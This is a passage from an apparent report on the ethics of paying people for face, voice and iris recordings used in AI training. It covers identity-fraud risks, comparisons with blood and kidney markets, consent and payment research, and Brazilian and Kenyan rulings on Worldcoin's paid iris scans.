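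Resale could also lead to identity fraud, without anyone stealing the recordings. Hub Labs' footage of people at work would be of little use to an identity thief, but a seller of talking-head videos could adopt the same open licence.

Leaving documents out of the sale still helps, but less than it used to, because documents also leak separately. A fraudster who can identify a face may be able to find the matching document. Biometric Update's *From face biometrics to ID forgeries* mentions an education consultancy that exposed more than 100,000 student passports and other documents. In 2026 a dark-web service claimed to have over 153 million American and Canadian driving licence records. *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on the resulting lawsuits.

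### What to check before recording

A contributor should check most carefully what the job asks for besides the recording. The German police agency LKA NRW accepts that an employer may want a video identity check, but says applicants should always refuse to open a bank account as part of one. It makes sense to refuse to open a crypto wallet too.

She should also find out who is asking. The Taiwanese audiobook post gave no clear pay rate and took applications only by private message, whereas a fraud hotline told the fact-checkers that normal job ads give a company name and proper contact details. MalwareTips' *Fake Research Assistant Job Collects Passport Selfies* suggests asking who owns the website that receives the document and whether the payroll department can confirm the job. It also warns that a real company's website proves nothing about the stranger who sent the text, so she should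 look up the company's number herself and call it.

These questions will expose a lazy fraudster, but a careful one can copy a real company's name and consent form. Honest projects also need personal details, like the Kenyan one that used ID numbers for payments. Participants therefore have reason to ask whether the company keeps a copy of their ID document, for how long, and whether anyone who can open the recordings can also open the document. A payment of $7 or $10 is very low for the risk if nobody can answer.

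A buyer can insist that the invented intermediary keep documents and payment records in a separate system from the videos and delete the copies it no longer needs. It would be safer still for a payment company to do the identity checks, so that the intermediary never holds the documents. These steps protect the records but not the videos, which a buyer can't make useless to a fraudster without ruining them for training.

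The buyer should also read the original advertisement and recording instructions, and phone some of the contributors. The buyer should ask whether they knew who was recording them, and whether anybody asked them to open an account or hold a blank piece of paper up to the camera. An avatar developer has no obvious reason to ask for footage of someone holding blank paper.

### What the contributor risks

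When a bank finds fraud on an account, it has the contributor's face on file and perhaps her name and address, while the person who used them may be in another country. She then has to explain why she made the video. A $10 receipt could make this harder, because it looks like evidence that she agreed. Newell's remark about people "willingly compromising their identities" suggests she might get little sympathy, even though Tang, at a rival company, says many sellers don't understand the deal.

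She may also end up in debt. LKA NRW warns that victims of the fake-job scheme usually learn about the account only later, and that claims for damages against them can be immense, depending on what the criminals did with the account.

Someone who sells recordings of her face is most likely to be criminally liable if she also hands over an account. Saitama Prefectural Police's *要警惕花言巧语！！*, a Japanese leaflet for Chinese speakers, says it is a crime to sell an account, or to open one in your own name for somebody else and hand it over. Its cartoons show police arresting people who took "easy" jobs collecting cash or parcels. Russians call a person who does this kind of work a dropper. Antipov (2026), in *Хотел заработать на пиццу, получил уголовную статью. Как студентов превращают в дропперов*, warns students that a job taken for pizza money can end in a criminal charge. Someone who sold only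 a video, and believed it was for AI training, has a much better defence, but she may have to prove what she believed.

LKA NRW advises anyone who has already passed such a check to have the account blocked, and anyone who has sent documents to a stranger to file a criminal complaint. They should save the advertisement and the chat before confronting anybody, because the people who wrote to Anastasia deleted theirs as soon as the questions started.

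## Deciding whether such recordings should be for sale at all

Someone who sells a video of her face may later find that a fraudster has used it to open a bank account in her name. One response is to ban the sale of such videos. Economists, philosophers and judges have argued about similar proposals for blood, kidneys and cells since about 1970. A common worry is commodification, or treating something as a good that people can price, sell and resell. Much of the argument applies to recordings, but recordings differ from blood in ways that change the answer.

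### Paid blood

The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss began the modern debate with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. In *The Gift of Blood* (1971), he estimated that buyers paid for about half of the 8 million units Americans supplied each year. Only 7% came from people who gave to strangers without payment, pressure or a blood debt to repay.

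Titmuss's most practical objection was about safety. No laboratory test could then detect hepatitis in a donation, so doctors relied on donors to tell the truth about their health, and a donor who needs the money has a reason to lie. Titmuss describes a study of 68 heart surgery patients at the National Institutes of Health, in which hepatitis developed in 53% of those who received almost entirely blood from paid donors and in none of those who received almost entirely volunteers' blood. The study was small, and some of the paid donors' blood came from another part of the country, which may explain part of the difference.

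Titmuss also objected that commercial blood banks drew on poor neighbourhoods, so blood moved from the poor to the rich. And he thought payment would drive away people who would have given blood for free, an effect now called crowding out.

The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that selling blood adds a choice without removing one, since anyone who wants to give blood still can. He saw no evidence that sales by some people make others less generous, and he didn't want society to "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation" where prices would work. *Altruism and Commerce* (Singer, 1973) quotes these passages and defends Titmuss. Singer argues that altruism may grow with use, and that a donor who knows patients can buy blood no longer feels that a stranger depends on her. He notes that unpaid donations in England and Wales rose by 277% between 1948 and 1968, while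 Japan, which began paying donors in the early 1950s, came to pay for 98% of its blood and still ran short. The comparison is suggestive, but these countries differed in many other ways.

Nobody tested crowding out properly for decades. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson offered 262 Swedish students the health examination that new donors have to take. One group got no payment, another got about $7, and a third could take the $7 or give it to a children's cancer charity. In those groups, 43%, 33% and 44% agreed to the examination, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Among women, the share fell from 52% to 30% with payment and returned to 53% with the charity option. Payment made no significant difference among men. The researchers hadn't predicted a gender difference or designed the study to find one, so the result for women is worth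 following up but isn't settled.

Larger experiments, however, found that rewards can increase blood donation. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Rewarding Altruism*, studied nearly 100,000 people in the United States, some of whom were offered gift cards worth $5 to $15 for giving blood. People offered a card were more likely to donate, and larger rewards had a greater effect. Part of the increase came from donors who switched to the drives with rewards, and donations fell briefly after the offer ended. In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, found that only the higher-value rewards increased donations, and that the blood was no less safe.

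Macis attributes the older, more pessimistic findings to unrepresentative samples and hypothetical questions. That doesn't quite fit the Swedish study, where the examination was real, but 262 students are still weak evidence against 100,000 people. Titmuss's argument about safety was stronger when he wrote. McLean and Poulton (1986), in *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market*, judged it badly put but substantially correct and thought AIDS had tragically reinforced it, though testing has improved a great deal since then.

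An avatar developer has little reason to worry that payment will crowd out volunteers, because few people would donate 20 minutes of video of their face to a commercial product anyway. Crowding out matters more for projects like Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud for a free public dataset. If such a project started to pay, it could let contributors give the money to charity, as in the Swedish study.

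The argument about honesty applies more directly. A reviewer who can hear background noise in a recording still can't tell whether the speaker lied about where he grew up, or whether the person on the other end of a phone call agreed to be recorded. A speaker who needs the money has a reason to hide either problem.

### Sold kidneys

The best-known study of kidney sellers, *Economic and health consequences of selling a kidney in India* (Goyal et al., 2002), surveyed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney an average of six years earlier. It found that 96% had sold to pay off debts. They received $1,070 on average, and three quarters were still in debt when interviewed. Average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, 86% said their health had worsened, and 79% would advise others against selling.

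According to World Hunger's *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Suceed* (2002), the sellers had been promised an average of $1,410 but received about a quarter less, and they still had debts to repay. Some of the women said their husbands had forced them to sell.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how similar families in debt would have done without selling a kidney. But later research has found similar results. *Why do people sell their kidneys?* (2024), a review of interview studies, reports that none of the sellers achieved financial freedom and that some fell further into debt. Health problems also persist in a legal market. Iran allows payment and has no waiting list for kidneys, but *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* cites reports that 60% of paid donors there had bad health outcomes.

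A contributor to a face dataset needs no operation, has no scar and can work the next day, so the strongest reason for banning kidney sales doesn't apply here. But the middleman plays a similar role in both trades. *The broker also told me that I will not have problems* (Shrestha, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a seller in Nepal, whose broker had said that people can survive on one kidney. That is true, but it leaves out almost everything a seller needs to know, much as an intermediary does when it tells contributors that their recordings will "help improve AI".

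### What a price does to a person

Even a sale that leaves the seller healthy and better off might be objectionable. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin gives the best-known version of this view in *Market-Inalienability* (1987). She distinguishes fungible property, which money can replace without loss, from personal property, which has become part of who someone is. A banknote is fungible, while a family home may be personal. She thinks that treating someone's own attributes as detachable goods with a price damages our idea of a person. She therefore argues that some things should be market-inalienable, meaning that people may give them away but not sell them.

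Radin takes seriously the domino theory that once some people sell something, everyone comes to think of it in terms of money. If strangers can buy a pint of blood for $50, a gift of blood starts to look like a gift of $50. But she doesn't assume this always happens, since people sell houses every day and still love their homes.

She also describes a double bind. Letting poor people sell something personal may deepen their subordination, but forbidding the sale and leaving them poor takes away money they need for food and rent. She proposes incomplete commodification, where the law permits the sale but restricts the market around it. For sex work, she would stop punishing the people who sell, but would ban brokers, recruitment and probably advertising.

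In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's later book on the subject, Arrow doubted that a legislature or court is better than the individual at deciding what is too personal to sell. He also found no clear evidence that talking about prices changes how people behave.

Arrow's first point is strong for faces, because people disagree so much about whether to sell the use of them. Victoria Lynn Carroll is mostly content to rent out her voice, while Xu Fang won't license his face at any price. A law that treated all recordings as too personal to sell would stop Carroll from renting out her voice, and it wouldn't protect Xu from companies that use people's faces without asking.

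Radin's distinction is still useful for sorting recordings. Footage of two hands folding a towel in a mock bedroom is close to fungible, since another pair of hands would do. A recording of a person's face and voice as they tell a painful story is about as personal as data can be. Chinese catalogues that sell faces in lots of 50, sorted by age and type, reflect something very close to the thinking she feared. Her proposal for brokers may be the most practical part of her theory here. A contributor could sell a recording to the developer who will use it, while the law or the contract barred anyone from reselling it.

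### Four tests for a harmful market

In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz (2010) judges a market by whether it harms people or prevents them from dealing with each other as equals. She rejects the idea that some goods are too special to be sold. She proposes four tests, and a bad enough result on just one can condemn a market.

People have weak agency when they don't understand what they are trading, or when somebody else trades on their behalf. Satz thinks the problem is especially likely when a long time passes between the deal and its consequences. A resold recording can have new consequences for decades. Unrestricted resale leaves people with weak agency however clear the consent form is, because even the intermediary can't name the later buyers.

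Vulnerability means that one side is so badly off that it will accept almost any terms. The other side can then exploit it, or take unfair advantage, even if both agree to the deal and gain from it. Satz gives the example of a desperate person who sells at a price nobody with a decent alternative would accept. The 500 yuan that a casting director offered the out-of-work Dai Zongqi comes close to this example. Contributors with other ways to earn the money aren't in that position, so whether this problem arises depends on whom the intermediary recruits. A high payment can also distort a poor person's judgement of the risks, which is a separate problem called undue inducement.

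Extreme harm to the person means that she falls below a basic level of welfare or loses control over her own life. The kidney sellers in Chennai suffered serious harm. Most people who sell recordings don't, though a contributor might if someone used her face to open a fraudulent account. That harm would be severe but, as far as anyone knows, rare.

Extreme harm to society is the hardest to judge. Satz means markets that make people servile or damage democracy, such as a market in votes. She also argues that sales by some people can reduce the choices of others. Child labour, for example, drives down adult wages until poor parents can't afford to keep their children out of work. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains her similar argument that once kidneys are for sale, lenders can demand one as collateral, so people who want to keep theirs find it harder to borrow.

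If most extras license their faces cheaply, casting agents could soon turn away those who refuse. The Shanghai agent who urges unknown actors to sell before prices fall expects something like this. It would be a real loss for actors, though it's hard to see it as being as serious as selling votes.

Satz wants the remedy to fit the problem. Better information helps with weak agency, and more income or other options help with vulnerability. She would close a market if trading itself undermines people's equal standing. Satz (2023) adds that a ban often drives the trade underground, as it has with kidneys. A ban on legal purchases of recordings would not stop the underground sellers of faces, and would push honest developers towards scraping.

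### If you may give it, may you sell it?

In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if you may do something for free, you may also do it for money. Selling child abuse images is wrong, for example, but payment isn't what makes it wrong, because giving them away is wrong too. Brennan and Jaworski accept that a particular sale can be wrong because the seller lies, uses force or creates a danger. In such cases they would change how the market works, by banning the lie or limiting the danger, and leave the good itself for sale.

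They also respond to the claim that putting a price on something insults it. They argue that the meaning of money depends on custom, so a society that sees payment for blood as an insult has a reason to change that custom if payment would save lives.

Their principle is a good argument against letting people donate face videos but not sell them. A thief can misuse a donated video as easily as a purchased one. Hub Labs' free, open licence puts contributors at more risk than a paid licence to a single developer would.

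Payment can still change who takes part and what they hide. The indebted sellers in Chennai would hardly have given a stranger a kidney for free. Brennan and Jaworski can answer that this calls for better rules on recruitment and disclosure, and for recordings that seems right. The bigger problem here is that the principle covers only what a person may give away, and no one person has the full right to give away a phone call or a video of a shared kitchen.

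### Who owns what came from the body

The leading American case is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1990. John Moore had leukaemia, and doctors at the university's Los Angeles medical centre removed his spleen in 1976. For years afterwards, his doctor had him travel from Seattle to give more samples. Meanwhile, the doctor and a colleague developed a cell line from Moore's cells, and the university patented it. Companies paid for access, and Moore sued for a share.

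The court held that Moore didn't own the cells after their removal, at least for the purpose of such a claim. It feared that ownership would expose researchers to lawsuits over cells they had received in good faith. But it held that doctors must tell patients about any research or financial interest that could affect their own medical judgement, and that Moore could sue over the failure to do so.

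Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, pointing out that a duty to disclose lets the patient refuse but gives him no way to consent in return for a share of the profits. Contributors are in much the same position if an intermediary explains its resale plans and offers one fixed payment, because they can turn down the offer but can't negotiate it.

*Moore* doesn't directly govern recordings, because it rests on the trust between doctor and patient, and a data company has no such relationship with its contributors. The copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, while the contributor may have separate rights over her likeness and personal data. An agreement in which she "sells her face" therefore transfers or limits several rights. Still, the court's compromise is a sensible minimum for a designer. Whoever owns the file, contributors should know before they agree that somebody plans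 to make money from it, and how.

Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951 without her knowledge, and laboratories have grown and sold them ever since. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, arguing that it had unfairly profited from selling products made with cells it knew had been taken without her consent. The two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms, and the estate has brought similar claims against other companies.

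Settlements set no precedent, so the law on ownership of cells has not changed since *Moore*, but they did change the risk for companies. A buyer that knows its material came from people who never agreed may face claims from their heirs 70 years later, and may decide to pay. The same risk gives AI developers a reason to ask where old recordings came from.

An earlier agreement with the Lacks family may be a more useful model, although it involved no money. In 2013 researchers published the genome of Henrietta Lacks's cells without asking her family, which exposed information about her living descendants. The National Institutes of Health then agreed to control access to the data and include family members on the committee that reviews requests to use it.

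Calling something an ordinary commodity can also have odd legal effects. Titmuss describes how hospitals in Kansas City preferred a non-profit blood bank to two commercial ones. A former banjo teacher co-owned one of the commercial banks, and a witness reported worms on its floor. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that the hospitals and the non-profit bank had illegally restrained trade in blood, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 1969. AI developers who agreed among themselves to avoid careless intermediaries could conceivably face a similar complaint.

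### Where the comparison with the body fails

Unlike a kidney, which can go to only one patient, a recording can be sold to any number of buyers, and the contributor keeps her face and can record it again. That greatly weakens the case for a ban based on bodily loss. It also weakens Arrow's case for the market, because no patient's life depends on an avatar video and a developer can often reuse existing footage. Society would lose less from restricting face sales than from a restriction that reduced the supply of blood.

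Unlimited resale makes the problem of weak agency much worse. A blood donor can picture roughly what will happen to the blood because it spoils within weeks, but each new holder of a video can copy it, combine it with other data or use it in a product nobody had thought of when it was recorded. A single payment is also harder to defend as fair when an intermediary can sell the same 667 hours twenty times, whereas a kidney broker earns only once from each kidney.

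Unlike a donated kidney, a recording can also be used against the person it came from. Someone could use it to open a bank account in her name or spread lies about her, and clients could use a model of her voice instead of hiring her. This strengthens Radin's claim that such things are personal, because a buyer who holds someone's face and voice can impersonate her. It gives less support to a rule against payment, for the reason Brennan and Jaworski give, which is that free recordings carry the same danger. It does support limits on who may hold the file and what they may do with it.

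The last difference is that a recording can reveal other people directly. A call contains a second voice, and a video of housework may show a child's drawings or a neighbour at the door. This is partly true of the body too, since the Lacks genome also revealed information about relatives. Arrow's claim that a market only adds a choice doesn't hold for the neighbour, who gets no choice and no money. Deleting bystanders' faces and voices helps, but the seller can't consent on their behalf.

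Together, these arguments make a strong case against selling identifiable faces and voices without any limit on resale, but they don't justify a general ban on paying people for recordings.

### Five ways to arrange the deal

Asking for recordings as *a gift* avoids using money to sway people who badly need it. This suits public projects whose purpose contributors share, such as speech recognition for a neglected language. It suits companies much less well, because they can sell what they got for free. Giving a recording also doesn't protect the giver from later misuse. ABC News reported in *Harvard agrees to $53M settlement over body parts stolen* (2026) that Harvard agreed to pay $53 million after a former morgue manager illegally sold remains from bodies donated to science. A project that accepts recordings as gifts therefore needs the same access controls as one that pays.

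*A wage for time* pays the contributor for the session whether or not anyone uses the result. It's simple, everyone gets the same money for the same work, and nobody has to put a value on a particular face, so it suits chores and gestures. But a wage covers only the work, so a designer who chooses one still has to settle the rights separately. Twenty minutes at Neon's old top rate would come to $6, which is reasonable for the talking but very little for permanent rights to someone's face.

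*A limited licence* lets a named developer use the recording for a stated purpose and period. It deals most directly with resale, since every new buyer has to ask permission. It also gives contributors a chance to raise the price if their recordings prove valuable, as the film star Joey Wang could when her three-year licence ends. The intermediary has to keep track of 2,000 people and their terms, which costs money. The trained model will still exist after the licence expires, so the agreement has to cover what happens to it.

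*An outright sale* is cheapest to run and gives the contributor all her money at once, even if the product fails. Some people will prefer that, and it's reasonable to allow it when the footage shows only hands in a studio. For faces and voices, it combines the worst of the problems above: the contributor doesn't know who the buyers will be, is paid only once and can't undo the sale. Some laws also prohibit it. Illinois, for instance, forbids private companies to sell or profit from people's biometric data.

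*Shared ownership* puts the recordings in a cooperative or trust that contributors control. It negotiates with buyers, rejects uses its members dislike and divides the income. If 2,000 people hold the only copy of their recordings, they have some bargaining power, which one person with a phone camera lacks. They could also set rules for what the recordings reveal about their community, much as the Lacks family helps to decide who sees the HeLa genome. Members may earn little, though. If a developer paid $100,000 for a licence and administration took $40,000, each member would get $30. A majority could also approve a use that some members hate, so each member would need the right to withhold their own recording from a deal.

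For the talking-avatar collection, a wage combined with a limited licence looks like the best starting point. The intermediary would pay everyone for the session, add a fee for the use of their likeness and license the recordings to a single developer. If a second developer wanted them, the intermediary would have to ask and pay the contributors again.

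## Deciding what to pay without undermining consent

Anyone who pays a wage or buys a limited licence still has to decide how much to pay. A designer who offers 2,000 people $1 each for their recordings may be told that she is exploiting them, but if she offers $100 each, she may be told that she is buying their consent. Medical researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because they also pay people to accept risks for someone else's benefit. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter to other research ethicists, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out that the official rules forbid undue influence but hardly say what makes influence undue.

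People who object to a payment may be concerned about coercion, undue inducement, exploitation or an unfair distribution of the gains. Paying more helps with some of these problems and may make others worse.

### Four objections to a payment

*Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) takes its definition of coercion from the philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller. One person coerces another by threatening to violate her rights, or to withhold something he owes her, when she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A mugger with a knife does this, and so does a doctor in a free health service who won't treat a patient unless she pays. An honest offer of money isn't coercive, because anyone who declines keeps everything she had. But an intermediary could coerce a contributor as the doctor does, by refusing to pay what it owes her for last week's recordings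 until she signs a wider licence.

The philosopher Joan McGregor disagrees, because she thinks an offer can coerce if the person's other options are so bad that she can't sensibly refuse. Largent and Fernandez Lynch reply that a surgeon who offers an operation doesn't coerce a cancer patient who will die without it. That seems right, though McGregor has noticed a real problem. Nobody has threatened an out-of-work actress who accepts 500 yuan for a year's use of her face, but the buyer may well be exploiting her.

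The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel says undue inducement has four parts: a person is offered something she wants, the offer is excessive or hard to resist, it leads her to judge badly, and her bad judgement exposes her to a serious risk of harm. If any part is missing, the offer is an ordinary inducement, like a salary. Emanuel concludes that undue inducement can't happen in properly approved medical research, because an ethics committee will already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks. Largent and Fernandez Lynch think he goes slightly too far, because a committee judges the risks for people in general. For example, a well-paid study that involves a blood transfusion might still tempt a Jehovah's Witness to act against her deepest beliefs. They expect such cases to be rare.

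Emanuel's argument is much less reassuring for face recordings, because many data companies have no ethics committee, and no committee could assess the risks of resale to unknown buyers.

Money might also undermine consent without affecting anyone's judgement. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) describe a person who distrusts the researchers and strongly wants to refuse, but can't turn the money down. She understands the risks but still feels that the decision wasn't really her own. They suggest looking for signs of this in how many people drop out or regret joining. Until there is better evidence, they would limit incentives to 100 euros. The limit covers only money meant solely to persuade, so researchers could still cover expenses and pay people for their time and trouble. Al, Brehaut and colleagues acknowledge that these categories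 are hard to separate and that there is little evidence about voluntariness.

Exploitation mainly means paying too little, and it can happen even when the contributor is glad of the money. Wertheimer considers a price fair if a competitive market would produce it. In *Payment in challenge studies*, Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) apply this test to volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect with a disease. They argue that volunteers should get at least the minimum wage because, like most workers, volunteers have little bargaining power. Existing prices for recordings are a poor guide to the competitive price, since contributors rarely know what the buyer will earn.

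Contributors can be paid fairly for a session and still get an unfair share of the gains if the intermediary keeps nearly all the resale income while they bear the risk of misuse. The gains can also be divided unfairly between groups if poor people supply the faces and richer people use the avatars. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, a paper about research in Kenya, discusses "ethics dumping", where researchers choose poor places because small payments are attractive there.

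Raising pay makes exploitation less likely, but it does nothing about coercion and may make undue inducement more likely. It could make distribution fairer or less fair, because contributors get a larger share of the income, but the offer may attract mainly those who need money most, who would then bear even more of the risk. Largent and Fernandez Lynch think ethics committees worry too much about overpayment and should ask whether participants are paid enough. Whether they are right depends partly on whether money distorts people's judgement.

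### Whether money makes people careless about risk

The best evidence from real decisions comes from RETAIN, a study published in 2021 in which Halpern and colleagues offered patients different sums to join two American trials. In a trial of ways to stop smoking, with 654 patients, 22% agreed to join without payment, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. Money made no clear difference in a trial that encouraged hospital patients to walk, with 642 patients, where 45% agreed without payment, 48% for $100 and 43% for $300.

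Halpern and colleagues also asked patients to rate the risk of taking part on a 10-point scale. If money made people overlook risk, a higher offer should weaken the link between seeing a study as risky and refusing to join. They measured this with an odds ratio, where 1 means no weakening. According to Physician's Weekly, they had decided in advance that any value below 2 would be acceptable. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 1.15 and 0.99, both well below that limit. Patients offered more money spent as long on the risk sections of the consent form as those offered less, and understood the trial equally well.

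A similar test found no sign that higher offers worked mainly on poorer patients. Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (2026) and found that incentives were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. This suggests that payment can spread participation more fairly, though Al and colleagues note that paid healthy volunteers still come mainly from poorer groups. People who sell recordings are probably more like these volunteers than like patients.

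A different kind of experiment did find that money changes how people look for information. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. Most could first choose between a video on reasons to eat insects and one on reasons not to. Of those offered $3, 81% chose the encouraging video, compared with 89% of those offered $30.

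The students decided whether to accept before they saw the insects. They then had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and state the lowest payment they would accept to eat them. Someone who had accepted $30 but now wanted $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

To find out whether a cap on payment would help, Ambuehl added up the gains *G* of the students who did well out of accepting and the losses *L* of those who did badly. A regulator who cares especially about the losers can give losses a high weight *α*, between 0 and 1, and should allow the offer if

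(1 − *α*)·*G* > *α*·*L*, which is the same as *α* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right was 0.183 for the $3 offer and 0.915 for the $30 offer. To allow $3 but forbid $30, a regulator would need an *α* both below 0.183 and at least 0.915, which is impossible, so any regulator strict enough to forbid the larger payment would also forbid the smaller one. Under another method of estimating the students' true prices, the larger payment increased losses as well as gains, but a cap was still never the best option.

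In a second experiment, 58 students in Germany could take between €20 and €80 in return for a 50% risk of losing €100. They first chose between a "Bold Advisor", who tended to recommend the gamble, and a "Cautious Advisor", who tended to advise against it. Higher pay raised the share of choices for the Bold Advisor from 30% to 47%. It also made people too optimistic. On average, they put their chance of avoiding the loss at 57% when it should have been 50%. But mistakes were only slightly more common at the higher payments, and a cap on payment again failed the test. The result held in another experiment with 348 people, including when the loss came three months after the payment.

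Ambuehl points out that looking for encouragement to accept an offer can be rational. When the payment is low, the more serious mistake is to accept something bad, so people look for reasons to refuse. A high payment means they also have a lot to lose by refusing something good.

These are reasonable grounds for worrying less about generous pay, but the experiments differ considerably from face recording. The patients were considering trials with ethics approval, and the students knew the most they could lose, whereas a contributor may face a harm of unknown size ten years later. The safest course for a designer is to show everyone the same explanation of the risks, because if contributors can choose what to watch, the better-paid ones will probably watch less about what could go wrong.

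### Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans

Regulators have been much more concerned than Ambuehl about payment undermining consent. The main cases concern World, formerly Worldcoin, which photographs people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and gives them a World ID to prove online that they are human. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, runs it. World is mostly an identity service, but it told reporters in São Paulo that the scans also help train software to tell irises apart.

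Ferreira and do Carmo (2025) found in *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* that about 400,000 people in São Paulo had sold iris scans in roughly three months. They each got about 600 reais ($105) in cryptocurrency, part of it immediately and the rest monthly over a year. Bruno, 26, wanted to invest in cryptocurrency and reasoned that his bank already used face recognition. But a person of about 60 in Heliópolis, one of the city's largest favelas, did it for the money and had no idea what the company did.

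In January 2025 the Brazilian data protection authority, ANPD, ordered the company to stop paying for scans. ANPD said payment weighs even more heavily on vulnerable people, according to The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*. ANPD's board rejected an appeal in February. Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed, and the board thought the payment interfered with both. Miriam Wimmer, the director who wrote the opinion, said many people didn't seem to know they were getting a global digital identity, which strengthened her view that they had agreed only for the money.

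The company returned in March with two proposals. First, it would separate the payment further from the scan. Staff at the scanning sites would no longer discuss the tokens, and users would have to install a separate mini-app, which would release the money gradually as they used the service. Second, the company would translate its websites into Portuguese and explain the project better, which ANPD welcomed.

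In *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, which the rest of the board adopted, Miola (2025) rejected the company's redesign because people would still get money for giving up their iris data. The board had told the company to stop the payment, but the company had only moved it. The company had earlier said it could suspend payments in Brazil within about 45 days without endangering its business.

The company's other proposal was to stop relying on consent and switch to another rule in Brazilian law, which allows companies to use sensitive data to prevent fraud and keep people safe when they identify themselves online. Miola refused because the data, the processing and the purpose were the same as before, and only ANPD's order had changed the situation. The company had said that consent gave people the most protection, so by its own account the switch would have left them less protected. Miola set a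 fine of 50,000 reais for each day of paid scanning if the company resumed it.

The opinion describes the ban as provisional. ANPD had not made a final decision on whether the consent was valid, and Miola accepted that ANPD might still find it valid.

Tools for Humanity says it complies with Brazilian law and that inaccurate reports and social media posts misled ANPD. It also says it doesn't store personal data, that the Orb erases the images, and that outside institutions such as universities hold only anonymised data. If true, this addresses some worries about privacy but not the objection to payment.

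The company later proposed paying people for referring others who got scanned, rather than for getting scanned themselves. The board rejected that too in August 2025 because money was still central to the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*. There seems to have been no later decision, so the ban apparently still applied in late 2026.

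### Kenya's ruling on tokens worth 7,000 shillings

In May 2025 Kenya's High Court held that Worldcoin had collected Kenyans' iris data unlawfully. The company had registered more than 350,000 people in 2023 and given each one tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, explains that the court found the consent was not free, specific or informed. The tokens put pressure on people to agree, especially poor people who didn't understand what they were giving up, and anyone who withdrew consent lost the tokens.

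The court also found that local agents had accepted the terms and conditions on users' behalf. The company hadn't assessed the risks to people's data as the law requires, had used one consent for several purposes, and had sent data abroad without showing that it was safe there. The judge ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the data commissioner's supervision. She banned further collection unless it carried out the assessment and got proper consent.

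The judge rejected arguments by Worldcoin's lawyers that the civil society groups behind the case had no right to sue and that this kind of court review didn't apply to private companies. Kenyan officials travelled to Germany to watch the deletion, and by November 2025 they had told the court it was complete. Nation's *Worldcoin* reports that the company's Kenyan operations remain suspended until it meets the legal requirements. As in Brazil, no later ruling seems to have changed this.

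The judgment probably doesn't reject "paid consent" in general, although Nation reads it that way. The case involved so many breaches that it's hard to know how the court would have treated a well-explained payment that people could keep after withdrawing. The Kenyan speech project that paid about 4,700 speakers was very different, because it had ethics approval and let people ask questions first. A designer should still treat the ruling as a warning, because the judge clearly saw the money as part of the reason the consent was invalid.

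### Who loses when a regulator bans payment

Miola says explicitly that under Brazil's order World may keep scanning irises if it fixes the problems with consent and stops paying people. Oddly, a poor person in São Paulo can therefore still give World her iris data but can't get $105 for it. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch write in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that failing to pay people for something they don't intend as a gift is "theft". That word is too strong when someone agrees to a free scan, but it is reasonable to ask whom the order protects.

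One answer is that few people would come without pay, so the company wouldn't get the same data for free. It presumably offered $105 because it expected this. In RETAIN's smoking trial, fewer than half as many people joined without payment as joined for $500. But the ban also takes an option away from those who then don't come, some of whom wanted and understood it.

Al and colleagues would reply that nobody has a claim to an incentive, so withholding one can't exploit anybody. This argument is more convincing for a publicly useful medical trial than for a company building a product. If the company gains from the data, a contributor can reasonably ask for a share, however the payment is classified.

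The order was defensible as a temporary measure while ANPD investigated, because a person can't get a new iris if something goes wrong. It would make a poor permanent rule, because it takes away the money and does nothing by itself to help the person in Heliópolis understand the scan. Kenya's court stopped the collection as well and had the existing data deleted, so the company couldn't take data for free.

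A company could better separate money from consent by paying everyone who comes to hear the explanation, including those who then refuse. In each of World's proposals, the money still depended on somebody's scan. It isn't clear whether ANPD would accept payment for attending the explanation. Its order covers only World IDs, but its reasoning could extend to other sensitive data.

### Pricing 2,000 recordings

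At $3 an hour, each contributor in the talking-avatar example would earn $1 for her 20 minutes, and the intermediary would pay $2,000 in total. At $15 an hour, those figures would be $5 and $10,000. Neither payment to a contributor is likely to overwhelm her judgement. But people have reportedly sold selfie videos to fraudsters for $5, so a low price doesn't prove that the seller has thought about the risk.

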